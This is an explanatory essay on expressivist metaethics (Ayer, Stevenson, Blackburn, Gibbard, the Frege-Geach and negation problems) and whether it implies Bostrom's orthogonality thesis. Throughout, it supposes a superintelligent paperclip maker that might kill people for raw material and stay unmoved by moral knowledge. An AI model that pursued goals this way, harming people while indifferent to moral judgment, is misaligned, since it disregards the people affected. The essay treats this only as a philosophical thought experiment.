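# Expressivism, Quasi-Realism and the Orthogonality Thesis

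## What are the orthogonality thesis and the puzzle about moral judgment and motivation?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a mind, natural or artificial, could combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any ultimate goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in 2012. People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often use it as a premise, because it means that a machine would not become benevolent just by becoming clever. Expressivism is an older family of views in metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what moral judgments are and whether anything makes them true. Expressivists think that someone who calls an act wrong is voicing an attitude toward it, such as disapproval, rather than describing a moral fact.

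The orthogonality thesis and the puzzle about moral judgment and motivation both raise the question of whether learning something can, by itself, change what an agent wants. If a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover that killing is wrong, and this discovery would necessarily motivate it, then very intelligent machines could not have some goals, which would count against the thesis. Whether this could happen depends partly on what kind of mental state a moral judgment is.

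### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and claims that almost every point on it represents a possible agent. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. In his deliberately odd examples, an extremely intelligent machine might have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating the digits of pi forever, or making as many paperclips as it can.

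Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental rationality, which is skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. This definition does not require that an agent's goals be worth having. He illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. When he plans ahead, the man prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on another day. Parfit thought such a man irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that. His argument requires only that the man may be very good at getting what he wants, and so may be intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

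The philosopher John Danaher (2012), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, called this a "dubious definitional game", because skill at planning may be what makes indifference to Tuesdays hard to maintain. He may be right about Parfit's man, whose attitude to Tuesdays conflicts with everything else he wants. It is harder to see how the objection applies to the paperclip maker, whose single goal has no others to conflict with.

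Bostrom admits some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis but considers them weak. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold complicated motives. A system may also have to connect a goal to its decisions before it counts as having that goal, which takes some processing power. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower thesis that excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to consult.

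Danaher reasonably asks whether high intelligence might rule out some goals if low intelligence rules out others. The limits at low intelligence come from a shortage of memory and processing power. A more intelligent system has more of both, so any limit at high intelligence would need a different cause.

The thesis is also only about what is possible. Bostrom notes that giving a superintelligent machine some chosen goal might be very hard in practice. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, adds that the thesis requires just one possible design for each goal, so it can be true even if many designs suit only a few goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values as unrealistic, arguing that perception, learning and reasoning evolved in organisms that had to survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. That may well be true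 of animals, but it does not show that every possible intelligence must have the values of an evolved one.

### Beliefs that bring their own motives

Bostrom himself raises the most important objection here, which Danaher sets out in steps. The more intelligent an agent is, the more accurate its beliefs are, including its moral beliefs. An agent with accurate moral beliefs is moved to act on them. Some goals are incompatible with accurate moral beliefs. So the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is that it cannot hold some final goals. On this argument, the paperclip maker would eventually learn that killing people for raw material is wrong, and so would acquire a motive to stop.

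The best-known reply comes from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Philosophers now call this the Humean theory of motivation. An everyday example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) shows the theory's appeal: a person can judge that an antibiotic will cure an infection without feeling any inclination to take it. If moral beliefs are like that, the paperclip maker could learn every moral truth and carry on as before, because it never cared about morality.

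Humeans often argue for their theory from what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, so contrary facts count against it. A desire has the opposite direction of fit, so the world not being as someone wants it is no reason to give up the desire. Humeans conclude that no single state could be both a belief and a desire. Their opponents reply that one state could be both if the two directions of fit attach to different contents. For example, a virtuous person might, in one state of mind, believe that a situation ought to be promoted and desire that it come about. The Humean theory is probably still the majority view, though philosophers continue to dispute it.

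Bostrom therefore does not want to depend on it, and he offers three ways the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong.

One is that other desires might be stronger. Even if moral beliefs motivate whoever has them, an agent with a strong enough standing desire for paperclips could feel that motivation and still make paperclips. Danaher doubts this because he thinks a moral belief gives its holder a decisive reason and so would motivate the holder very strongly. Bostrom seems to be right here. Contemporary philosophers have mostly rejected the idea that grasping a moral requirement produces overriding motivation, and it is easy to find people who break promises they believe they should keep.

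Bostrom also suggests that an agent might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring the motivating beliefs. Danaher finds this strange, since good means-ends reasoning surely requires accurate beliefs about the world. It does require accurate beliefs about things like chemistry or how people respond to threats, but it is less clear whether it requires moral beliefs. *the domain of orthogonality*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that it often does, because nobody can predict human behaviour well without understanding the morals that guide it. Yet an agent can know what people consider wrong, and use that knowledge to predict their behaviour, without itself judging anything wrong.

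Last, a very intelligent system might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires, in which case a theory about how beliefs motivate would not apply. This is the weakest of the three. Bostrom adds that designers would have to be able to direct the system at any given final goal, and Danaher points out that this more or less restates the thesis.

### Three claims about "killing is wrong"

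The argument over whether beliefs can motivate is part of a larger puzzle. The philosopher Michael Smith put it at the centre of metaethics in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, and Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, still defends it as the best way to understand why the main theories exist. In simplified form, the puzzle consists of three claims:

- Moral judgments are beliefs, which can be true or false in the same full sense as beliefs about the world (cognitivism).
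- Whoever sincerely judges an act right or wrong is necessarily moved to some degree (motivational internalism).
- Belief alone never moves anyone to act, and a separate desire is always necessary (the Humean theory).

Each claim is plausible. "Killing is wrong" looks like a description, much as "killing is common" does. If a campaigner against abortion sincerely changes her mind about it, her friends expect her to stop joining the protests, which suggests a close link between moral judgment and motivation. The antibiotic case supports Hume's view.

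Suppose Anna judges that killing is wrong. If cognitivism is true, her judgment is a belief. If internalism is true, she could not make that judgment without being at least somewhat averse to killing. So if both are true, nobody could have this belief without some such aversion. But Humeans hold that beliefs and desires are, in Hume's phrase, "distinct existences", so that a person could have any given belief and lack any given desire. They must therefore allow that another person, Ben, could have exactly Anna's belief about killing and not be moved by it at all.

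Any account of Ben contradicts internalism, cognitivism or the Humean theory. If he judges that killing is wrong, then a person can make a moral judgment and remain unmoved, and internalism is false. If he does not, then Anna's judgment involves more than the belief she shares with him, and cognitivism is false. If Ben is impossible, then the belief guarantees the motive, and the Humean theory is false. Supposing that all human beings happen to want to avoid wrongdoing does not solve the problem. It would explain why nobody like Ben has turned up, but internalists claim that nobody like him could exist.

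The main schools differ over what to say about him:

| School | Gives up | What its members say about Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Non-cognitivists, such as A. J. Ayer | Cognitivism | He does not really judge that killing is wrong |
| Externalists, such as Philippa Foot | Internalism | He judges that killing is wrong and does not care |
| Anti-Humeans, such as John McDowell | The Humean theory | He could not exist: anyone with Anna's full belief would be moved |

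Expressivists are non-cognitivists. Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, the leading expressivists of recent decades, explain moral judgment in terms of attitudes, accepted norms or plans, all of which guide action. This makes moral motivation easy to explain, since a person who makes a sincere moral judgment already has a state of mind that moves her. Finlay (2012), in *Metaethics*, notes that those who reject the Humean theory can also treat moral judgments as a third kind of attitude, with features of both belief and desire.

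The contradiction is sharp only if internalism has no exceptions, but people who are depressed or weak-willed sometimes judge that they should do something and feel no motive to do it. Star, in *Smith, Michael*, explains that Smith therefore adopts a milder version, on which a person who judges an act right is either moved to do it or practically irrational. The philosopher David Brink replied that this version removes the inconsistency altogether. Smith disagrees, though he too thinks the conflict is only apparent. He holds that moral judgments are beliefs about what we would all want if we were fully rational, and that rationality requires a person's desires to conform to such beliefs, but that the desires are separate states that may be missing. He concedes that his analysis does not show that fully rational people would come to want the same things.

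Cognitivism is distinct from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels. Realists are cognitivists, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* notes, a cognitivist can instead be an error theorist. The error theorist J. L. Mackie thought that moral judgments are beliefs about objective values, and that these beliefs are false because there are no such values. So someone can reject realism without being an expressivist.

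### Implying, presupposing and being compatible

A position in metaethics may not settle whether the orthogonality thesis is true, so it helps to distinguish three relations between them. A metaethical view implies the thesis if the view could not be true while the thesis was false. The thesis presupposes a view if the thesis could not be true unless the view was. A view is merely compatible with the thesis if the two could be true together but neither settles whether the other is true.

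Bostrom says that the orthogonality thesis can draw support from the Humean theory but does not presuppose it, and he gives three fallback arguments meant to establish this. The Humean theory does not imply the thesis either. If beliefs cannot produce motives, then intelligence cannot lead to good goals through beliefs alone, which answers one objection to the thesis. But intelligence might constrain goals in other ways. Perhaps highly intelligent agents could not sustain certain combinations of desires, as Danaher suspects in the case of the man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays.

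The LessWrong post *How many philosophers accept the orthogonality thesis?* mistakenly equates denying the thesis with accepting both moral realism and internalism. Using the public answers to the PhilPapers survey, a poll of professional philosophers, it counts everyone with a definite position who did not hold that combination, and concludes that 66% of philosophers accept the thesis. Commenters objected that moral truths might exist but lie beyond the reach of some very powerful minds. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, likewise says that realism threatens the thesis only if a sufficiently intelligent agent could also learn the moral truth and would be compelled to act on it. The commenters added that even if the combination did rule out the thesis, a philosopher could reject the thesis for some other reason.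 The 66% are therefore philosophers who lack one particular reason to deny the thesis, and they do not necessarily accept it.

The word "internalism" also covers different claims. Yudkowsky grants that the orthogonality thesis contradicts what he calls "universalist moral internalism", the position that what is right must motivate any being that understands it. Ordinary internalism is a claim about those who make moral judgments, so it is compatible with a machine that is never moved by morality, as long as the machine makes no moral judgments. Philosophers also developed these positions with humans in mind, whereas Bostrom's thesis covers every possible agent. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, argues that many familiar versions of metaethical theories may need substantial revision before they apply to AI systems.

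Expressivism therefore raises two questions. The first is whether it implies that an agent of any intelligence could have any goal, or is merely consistent with that claim. The second is whether critics of the orthogonality thesis can make use of quasi-realism, Blackburn's project of showing that expressivists may speak of moral truth, error and knowledge as realists do. If expressivists can say that killing really is wrong and that some people know it, critics may be able to use the same language to argue that a system that knows enough must come to have good goals.

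## What do Blackburn and Gibbard say a moral judgment is?

Blackburn and Gibbard both rely on a distinction between expressing an attitude and reporting it. Someone who says "I dislike this play" makes a claim about her own psychology, which is false if she is secretly enjoying it. If she boos instead, she shows her dislike without claiming anything about herself. In *Ethical Subjectivism and Expressivism*, Sinclair compares reporting an attitude to a psychiatrist describing a patient's state of mind, and expressing one to cheering for a football team.

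Subjectivists think that moral judgments are reports, so that "lying is wrong" means roughly "I disapprove of lying", whereas expressivists think that moral judgments are more like boos and cheers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* explains why expressivism is supposed to account better for disagreement. Suppose Jones says that lying is wrong and Smith says that it is not. According to subjectivists, Jones has reported disapproving of lying and Smith has reported not disapproving of it. Both reports could be true, so Jones and Smith have not disagreed. According to expressivists, they have voiced conflicting attitudes.

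Expressivists try to explain why "murder is wrong" means what it does. Their explanation is that people use the sentence to voice an attitude to murder. Sinclair points out that they are not translating moral sentences into psychological ones, though expressivism is easy to misread that way.

### Ayer and Stevenson

Philosophers call the early versions of this view emotivism. A. J. Ayer came to it from logical positivism, the doctrine that a sentence states something only if it is true or false by definition or if observation could confirm it. He thought moral sentences failed both tests, so he concluded that they state nothing. In his account, "lying is wrong" expresses the same thing as "Lying!!", where the exclamation marks show a special kind of moral disapproval.

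C. L. Stevenson began instead with how people use moral words. He thought they use them more to influence than to inform each other, and he was impressed by moral claims' pull on motivation, which he called their "magnetism". He rejected subjectivism partly because it would let people settle moral questions by introspection or a popular vote. He also distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two people may disagree about the death penalty because only one believes it deters murderers. Even if they come to agree about deterrence, one may still favour the penalty and the other oppose it.

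Most of what Blackburn and Gibbard added to emotivism was meant to fill two large gaps. Ayer never explained how moral disapproval differs from other kinds of disapproval, and both he and Stevenson concentrated on simple sentences that a speaker sincerely asserts.

### Blackburn's attitudes

In *Spreading the Word* (1984), Blackburn argues that people project their attitudes onto the world. Suppose a woman sees some boys tormenting a cat. She notices the cat's pain and the boys' laughter, is horrified, and says that what they are doing is wrong. Blackburn thinks that she has noticed nothing beyond the pain and the laughter, and that she is speaking as though her reaction were another feature of the scene. The idea comes from Hume, who wrote that taste gilds and stains objects with colours borrowed from our own feelings. Unlike error theorists such as Mackie, Blackburn does not think that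 people who talk this way are making a mistake.

Blackburn pictures a person's moral sensibility as something that takes in beliefs and produces attitudes. The woman's sensibility takes in her beliefs about the boys and the cat and produces disapproval. Two people with the same beliefs about the scene could therefore react differently if they had different sensibilities.

Blackburn uses this picture to explain supervenience, the rule that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If it was wrong for Stan to lie to his teacher but not to his mother, something else about the two lies must have been different. Almost everyone accepts this rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Blackburn thinks it puzzling that anyone who understands moral words must accept it, even though no description of an act in non-moral terms logically entails a moral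 verdict on it. He answers that people make moral judgments to guide their choices among the natural features of the world, and they could not do this if their verdicts varied between cases they took to be exactly alike. This is a good explanation, but it does not show that expressivism is true, because those who think that moral properties simply are natural properties can explain the rule at least as easily.

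In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Blackburn uses the image of a staircase to describe how an attitude can become a moral one. The staircase starts with simple likes and dislikes, such as a dislike of liver, and rises to a more insistent hostility to some kind of behaviour or character, and then to reactions to other people's reactions. If you are angry about how your neighbour spends his evenings, I may be annoyed with you for being angry, and say that it is none of your business. If I instead share your anger and want other people to share it too, I am starting to treat the matter as a moral one. At the top, I regard the anger as compulsory and am hostile to anyone who does not feel it.

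This partly fills the first gap in emotivism. Blackburn does not need a special moral feeling, because the state at the top of the staircase consists of ordinary attitudes, some of which are about other attitudes. For example, someone who thinks cruelty is wrong minds if other people enjoy it, whereas someone who merely dislikes liver does not mind if others like it.

### Gibbard's norms

Gibbard begins *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) with judgments about what is rational. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. People who fully understand this can still disagree about whether it is rational to confess. They do not seem to disagree about any fact, or about what "rational" means. Gibbard thinks they disagree because they accept different norms. A norm is a rule that classifies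 acts, described in non-moral terms, as forbidden, permitted or required. To call an act rational is, roughly, to express acceptance of norms that permit it.

He then explains moral judgments in terms of judgments about which feelings are rational. Roughly, an act is wrong if it would be rational for the person who did it to feel guilty and for other people to resent it. Because "rational" expresses acceptance of norms, "wrong" expresses acceptance of norms for feelings. Gibbard (2007), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, says that this is what distinguishes thinking an act wrong from thinking it silly or imprudent. He gives the example of feeling a flash of resentment when someone takes a piece of cake he had hoped to eat. His resentment may subside when he reflects that the other person had as much right to the cake as he did. Gibbard later added a third feeling, a guilt-tinged aversion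 to acts one is only contemplating.

Gibbard identifies accepting a norm with the state of mind that disposes a person to avow the norm in open discussion and tends to make it govern what she later does and feels. Sinnott-Armstrong (1993), in *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism*, gives the example of people who discuss famine relief, conclude that they ought to contribute, and are moved by this to give money when the next famine occurs. Someone who smokes out of habit, by contrast, need not accept any norm that permits smoking.

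Sinnott-Armstrong objects that a person can accept a norm without being governed by it. A gambler might conclude that he is morally required to report his winnings. If he is sure that nobody will catch him, he may still have no motive to report them and feel nothing when he leaves them out. If accepting a norm requires being governed by it, Gibbard has to deny that the gambler accepts this one. If avowing the norm is enough, the theory is no longer distinctively expressivist, because everyone agrees that people tend to avow what they believe. Gibbard's best reply is probably that being governed by a norm is a tendency, which need not show itself on every occasion. That is plausible for a gambler who is honest in other parts of his life, but less plausible for someone whose avowed norms never affect what he does or feels.

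Gibbard also needs to distinguish norms that a person thinks binding on everyone from those she adopts only for herself. A woman who has given up alcohol may accept a norm against drinking without thinking that people who drink are irrational. Gibbard says that she treats the norm as optional if she also accepts a higher-order norm (a norm about which norms to accept) that permits people to reject it. If her higher-order norms require everyone to accept it, she treats it as a requirement of rationality. This resembles the top of Blackburn's staircase. Sinnott-Armstrong replies that she might regard the higher-order norm as optional too, and that adding a third level only raises the same question. The objection shows that Gibbard has not fully analysed what it is to claim objectivity, though two or three levels may be all that most people have.

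### From norms to plans

In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Gibbard changed his account of the state that a normative judgment expresses, which he now takes to be a plan or something much like one. On this view, a person who asks what she ought to do is asking what to do, and she answers by deciding. Similarly, to judge that Caesar should not have crossed the Rubicon is to plan not to cross it if one were ever in exactly his position. Some philosophers find it implausible that people make such plans.

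Plans suit Gibbard's purpose because they can be inconsistent with each other. Schroeter and Schroeter, in *Is Gibbard a Realist?*, give the example of deciding whether to court someone. Until you decide, either answer is open to you. Once you decide to, you are committed to not intending anything inconsistent with that decision. Gibbard extends this idea from actions to feelings, so that judging resentment unwarranted is like planning not to feel it. He admits this sounds artificial, since nobody can choose what to feel.

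Deciding what to do differs from concluding what one ought to do, because options can tie. A donkey midway between two equally good bales of hay has to pick one, but it would be wrong to say it ought to pick the left one. Gibbard therefore divides planning into two stages. A person first forms her preferences, and then, if several options tie for best, she picks one. Normative judgment belongs to the first stage. To think an act okay is to rule out preferring any alternative to it. A person ought to do an act if it is okay to do it and not okay to leave it undone.

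Real plans have gaps. A student may have decided what to do if the fire alarm rings during an exam, but not what to do if the examiner faints. Gibbard asks us to imagine a plan that covers every situation anyone could be in, which he calls a hyperplan. Morton, in *Gibbard's Principle of Commitment*, describes the state of mind that would go with it, which Gibbard calls a hyperstate. A person in a hyperstate has a belief about every question of fact and a plan for every contingency, all consistent with each other.

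Nobody could have a complete set of beliefs and plans, but Gibbard uses the idea of one to define what an ordinary person's judgments commit her to. She could fill in her missing beliefs and plans in many ways without changing her mind about anything she has settled. If a judgment is part of every resulting set, she is committed to it, even if she has never thought about it.

### The Frege-Geach problem

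The other gap in emotivism concerns moral words in longer sentences. Suppose Carla phones her boss to say that she is too ill to work, and consider this argument:

- Lying is wrong.
- If lying is wrong, then what Carla did was wrong.
- So what Carla did was wrong.

The argument is clearly valid, since anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion. But an emotivist has difficulty saying why. The words "lying is wrong" express disapproval of lying when someone asserts the first premise, but not when she asserts the second, which she can accept without objecting to lying at all. She may believe only that Carla lied, and that her lie is as bad as any other. If the meaning of "lying is wrong" is the disapproval it expresses, then the words have different meanings in the two premises. The argument would then be invalid for the same reason as this one, said of a woman standing by a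 river: "Carla is at the bank, and banks lend money, so Carla is somewhere that lends money."

The philosopher Peter Geach raised this objection in the 1960s, building on Gottlob Frege's observation that a thought has the same content whether or not anyone asserts it. The objection applies to all complex sentences, including "Is lying wrong?" and "I wonder whether lying is wrong".

An expressivist cannot solve the embedding problem just by pointing out that "wrong" is grammatical after "if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies* describes an example from the philosopher Jamie Dreier. Imagine that people get each other's attention by calling "Hiyo, Bob!", and later start saying "Bob is hiyo" for the same purpose. The sentence "If Bob is hiyo, then there is a dingo about" would be grammatical, but nobody would know what it meant. Expressivists therefore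 have to explain what state of mind a conditional expresses.

Blackburn answered in 1984 that the second premise expresses an attitude to a combination of attitudes. Someone who accepts it approves of letting disapproval of what Carla did follow from disapproval of lying. If she disapproves of lying but not of what Carla did, she has what Blackburn calls a "fractured sensibility". Critics replied that a fractured sensibility is not a contradiction. If I say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", something has gone wrong with me, but what I have said could be true. Similarly, a person with a fractured sensibility fails to live up to an attitude she approves of, which looks more like a defect of character than a mistake in logic.

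### Pairs of worlds and norms

Gibbard solves the problem without attitudes about attitudes. He starts from the common idea that to believe something is to rule out some ways the world might be. Philosophers call each complete way the world might be a "possible world". Gibbard pairs each possible world with each complete and consistent system of norms, and says that a judgment rules out some of these pairs. Beliefs about facts rule out pairs because of the world in them, and purely normative judgments rule them out because of the norms. Many judgments depend on both the world and the norms.

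Suppose, as a simple example, that only one fact is in doubt, whether Carla lied or was really ill, and that there are only two systems of norms. One forbids only lying, and the other permits everything. (Strictly, the norms behind "wrong" concern guilt and resentment, but that makes no difference here.) This gives four pairs. What Carla did is wrong only in the pair in which she lied and the norms forbid lying.

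| Judgment | Carla lied; norms forbid lying | Carla lied; norms permit lying | Carla was ill; norms forbid lying | Carla was ill; norms permit lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla lied | stays | stays | out | out |
| Lying is wrong | stays | out | stays | out |
| If lying is wrong, what Carla did was wrong | stays | stays | out | stays |
| What Carla did was wrong | stays | out | out | out |
| What Carla did was not wrong | out | stays | stays | stays |

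"Lying is wrong" rules out both pairs in which the norms permit lying. The conditional rules out only the pair in which the norms forbid lying but Carla was ill, because that is the only pair in which lying is wrong and what Carla did is not. Someone who has no objection to lying can accept the conditional, because it rules out neither pair in which lying is permitted.

A person who accepts both premises has one pair left, in which Carla lied and the norms forbid lying. What Carla did is wrong in that pair, so that person is committed to the conclusion. The argument is valid because denying the conclusion would rule out the last pair too, leaving no consistent way to complete the person's beliefs and norms. "Lying is wrong" contributes the same set of pairs whether it appears alone or after "if", so its meaning does not change between the premises.

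The method also works for other connecting words. A sentence formed with "and" leaves open the pairs that both of its parts leave open, and a sentence formed with "or" leaves open the pairs that at least one part does. The 2003 version has the same structure but uses hyperplans instead of systems of norms.

In this small model the premises also seem to prove that Carla lied, but only because neither system forbids anything except lying. If a third system forbade disloyalty, a person could accept both premises and think that Carla was ill but had been disloyal.

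The table also shows why a fact alone does not settle a moral question. Accepting that Carla lied still leaves two pairs, one in which the norms forbid lying and one in which they permit it. To conclude that Carla acted wrongly, a person must also rule out the norms that permit lying. This is Gibbard's version of Hume's claim that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" alone.

Sinnott-Armstrong agrees that the pairs explain why such arguments are valid, but points out that a moral realist could use the pairs too. Someone might analyse beliefs about causes as ruling out combinations of causal laws and events, and still think that causal laws are part of an independent world. Similarly, a realist could treat the choice between systems of norms as a choice between beliefs about moral facts. He is right, so the pairs are not evidence for expressivism. Gibbard's view is expressivist because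 he claims that ruling out a norm is a state that guides action and feeling.

That claim makes it harder to explain why a person should avoid inconsistency. A realist can say that inconsistent judgments cannot all be true. In 1990 Gibbard said instead that inconsistent people find it hard to be taken seriously in discussion. Sinnott-Armstrong replies that he does not stop talking to his boss or a friend just because their views are inconsistent, and that inconsistency sometimes seems to help politicians. Gibbard has a better answer once he moves to plans, since nobody can carry out two conflicting plans.

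Cian Dorr has raised a different worry, about reasoning from moral judgments to facts. Suppose I accept that if hitting Sam is wrong, George will hit him. If I then come to think that hitting Sam is wrong, I may conclude that George will hit him. But according to expressivists I have only changed my attitude to hitting Sam, so I seem to have formed a belief about George by something like wishful thinking. Some expressivists reply that they only need to explain why the argument is valid. Mark van Roojen, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of this debate, disagrees, because logic can show that a combination of judgments is inconsistent but not which to give up, and a sensible choice may depend on the person's evidence.

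### The problem of negation

The most serious difficulty that remains concerns the word "not". Nicholas Unwin pointed out that it can go in three places in the sentence "Jon thinks that lying is wrong":

- Jon does not think that lying is wrong. (He may never have considered it.)
- Jon thinks that not lying is wrong. (He thinks people must lie.)
- Jon thinks that lying is not wrong. (He thinks people may lie.)

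If thinking that lying is wrong is disapproving of lying, there are only two places for "not". Jon may not disapprove of lying, which means he does not think lying is wrong, or he may disapprove of not lying, which means he thinks not lying is wrong. Neither is the same as thinking that lying is not wrong, so it is unclear what attitude someone expresses by saying "lying is not wrong".

The obvious solution is to name the missing attitude, calling it tolerance for example, but Schroeder (2008) argues in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation* that this leaves out the main thing to be explained, which is why disapproving of something is inconsistent with tolerating it. Believing that grass is green is inconsistent with believing that it is not, because the two beliefs are the same attitude towards contradictory contents. Intentions conflict in the same way. But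 disapproval and tolerance of lying are different attitudes towards the same thing, and Schroeder thinks there are few good examples of that kind of inconsistency.

Tolerance also cannot be a hidden form of disapproval. Suppose "whistling is not wrong" expressed disapproval of something incompatible with whistling, and "not whistling is not wrong" expressed disapproval of something incompatible with not whistling. These two objects of disapproval would be incompatible, so it would be inconsistent to accept both sentences. But most people accept both, because they think it does not matter whether anyone whistles.

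Schroeder thinks that Gibbard's theory does not solve the problem. In the table, "what Carla did was not wrong" rules out exactly the pair that "what Carla did was wrong" leaves. That gives the right logic, but it identifies the state of mind only as whichever one is inconsistent with judging that Carla acted wrongly. Schroeder says that Gibbard offers only optimism that such a state exists. He makes a similar complaint about Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons, who hold that each kind of complex sentence has its own new kind of attitude and take the conflicts among these attitudes as basic. He also argues that Gibbard's 2003 theory gets the logic wrong. Its ideal planners are never indifferent between doing something and not doing it, so thinking that lying is not wrong becomes the same as thinking that people must lie.

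Dreier proposed to correct this by distinguishing indifference from indecision. A planner who is indifferent about whistling, unlike one who is undecided, has made up her mind that it does not matter. Gibbard's account of "okay", from his 2006 lectures, suggests something similar. Someone who thinks that lying is okay has ruled out preferring not to lie, which is different from preferring to lie and from having no view. Schroeder could still ask why ruling out a preference is inconsistent with having it. That seems easier to answer than his question about tolerance, because ruling out a preference is an attitude toward that preference.

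Schroeder's own solution adds structure to the attitude. He suggests that someone who thinks lying wrong is in favour of blaming people for lying. This gives "not" the missing place, since Jon can be in favour of not blaming people for lying. Thinking lying wrong and thinking it not wrong then conflict because they are the same attitude to contradictory things. But to deal with sentences that mix moral and factual claims, Schroeder has to treat factual beliefs as being in favour of something too, so that believing that grass is green is being in favour of proceeding as if it were, though expressivists started by contrasting moral judgments with beliefs of that sort. Schroeder expected further trouble with tense and with words like "might" and "all", and suggested that this counts against expressivism.

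Other expressivists have tried to show that they do not need Schroeder's solution. *Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem for Expressivism* (2014) argues that the same shortage of places for "not" occurs in some sentences that have nothing to do with morality, and disappears once we make their hidden quantifiers (words like "all" and "some") explicit. *Inferential Expressivism and the Negation Problem* (2021) explains "not" in terms of two basic attitudes, assent and dissent, and takes the conflict between them as given. It argues that this explains no less than Schroeder's approach, which also has to take something for granted, as any explanation of inconsistency must. This seems to be the strongest reply, but philosophers have not settled the matter, and taking the conflict between attitudes as a starting point is what Schroeder objected to.

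The dispute about the orthogonality thesis depends only partly on these problems. If expressivists cannot explain negation, their theory of moral language is at best incomplete, and an argument about the goals of machines that relies on it is weaker as a result. But that argument is mostly about whether an agent that makes simple judgments such as "killing is wrong" must be in a state that moves it to act. Where the argument also concerns consistency, it requires that attitudes can conflict and that a reasoner can be committed to more than it has explicitly decided. Intentions and plans have both features, whichever account of "not" is right.

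## Does expressivism imply that any goal can go with any intelligence?

A short argument suggests that it does. If moral judgments are attitudes, such as approval and disapproval, then facts do not make them true or false. A more intelligent agent will usually know more facts, but none of them can show that its basic attitudes are mistaken. So however intelligent they become, two agents that start with different attitudes have no reason to end up with the same ones, and a machine that cares only about paperclips can go on doing so.

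A commenter on LessWrong argued that non-cognitivism, the family of views to which expressivism belongs, seems to imply the orthogonality thesis. The commenter allowed a possible exception for goals that greater intelligence might reveal to be logically incoherent. Another commenter replied that non-cognitivism does not strictly imply the thesis, because a non-cognitivist could consistently hold that the relevant attitudes converge as intelligence increases. The second commenter found such convergence implausible, and thought this might explain why non-cognitivists are more willing to accept the thesis, if they are.

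The reply is correct. Suppose every mind above some level of intelligence came to care about anything that can suffer. Their statement "cruelty is wrong" could still express disapproval of cruelty, as expressivists claim. The short argument assumes that agents with no reason to converge need not converge, but attitudes can change without a reason. Many people lose their taste for very sweet food as they grow up, without discovering any fact that proved their childhood taste wrong. Greater intelligence might change attitudes in a similar way.

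The argument also applies only to attitudes that do not depend on beliefs. A machine might want to buy a steel mill because it expects the mill to produce cheap wire, and lose interest when it learns that the mill has closed. Its liking for paperclips does not depend on a belief of this kind.

A larger gap is that expressivism is a theory about moral judgments, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about goals, and a paperclip maker might make no moral judgments at all. To derive the thesis from expressivism, we have to add that facts cannot show a final goal to be mistaken either, and that any such goal could exist alongside any beliefs and abilities. Humeans about motivation accept something close to this, and most expressivists are Humeans, but so are many people who think that moral judgments are beliefs. Most of the support for the thesis comes from these added claims, which would support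 it about as well if expressivism were false.

### One world and two systems of norms

Gibbard's pairs of possible worlds and systems of norms make the argument more exact. Imagine a machine that knows every fact, counting as facts only what we can state without moral or other normative words. It knows how many paperclips it could make from the iron in a human body (perhaps three or four), how much the victims would suffer, and what other people would think of the killing. In Gibbard's terms, it has ruled out every possible world except the actual one. Now take two systems of norms:

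- F forbids killing people to make paperclips.
- R requires killing people whenever doing so would produce more paperclips.

Call the actual world w, and let N be the set of all complete and consistent systems of norms, including F and R. A purely factual judgment rules out worlds and treats all systems of norms alike. Complete factual knowledge therefore leaves w paired with every member of N. This set of pairs, {w} × N, includes (w, F) and (w, R).

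The machine's judgments commit it to a further judgment only if that judgment holds in every remaining pair. "Killing people for paperclips is wrong" does not hold in (w, R), and "killing people for paperclips is not wrong" does not hold in (w, F). So the machine's knowledge commits it to neither judgment, and it could accept R without making a factual or logical mistake. Similarly, learning that Carla lied did not settle whether lying is wrong, and learning everything else about the world would not have settled it either.

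This is compatible with supervenience, the rule that two acts cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way. As Morton explains, Gibbard argues that everyone is committed to a version of this rule, on which whether an act is okay supervenes on its "prosaically factual properties". The rule applies within each system. F and R each give the same verdict on any two killings that are alike in every factual respect, though they disagree about what that verdict should be. Both systems satisfy the rule, so it does not imply that the facts favour either one.

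Sinnott-Armstrong's point that realists can use the pairs too applies here, since a realist may say that the machine has missed the fact that killing is wrong. Gibbard's derivation assumes that moral judgments are not factual, so it cannot prove that they are not. It also assumes that R is consistent. If R contained a hidden contradiction, R would not belong to N, and the machine would have to reject it on logical grounds alone.

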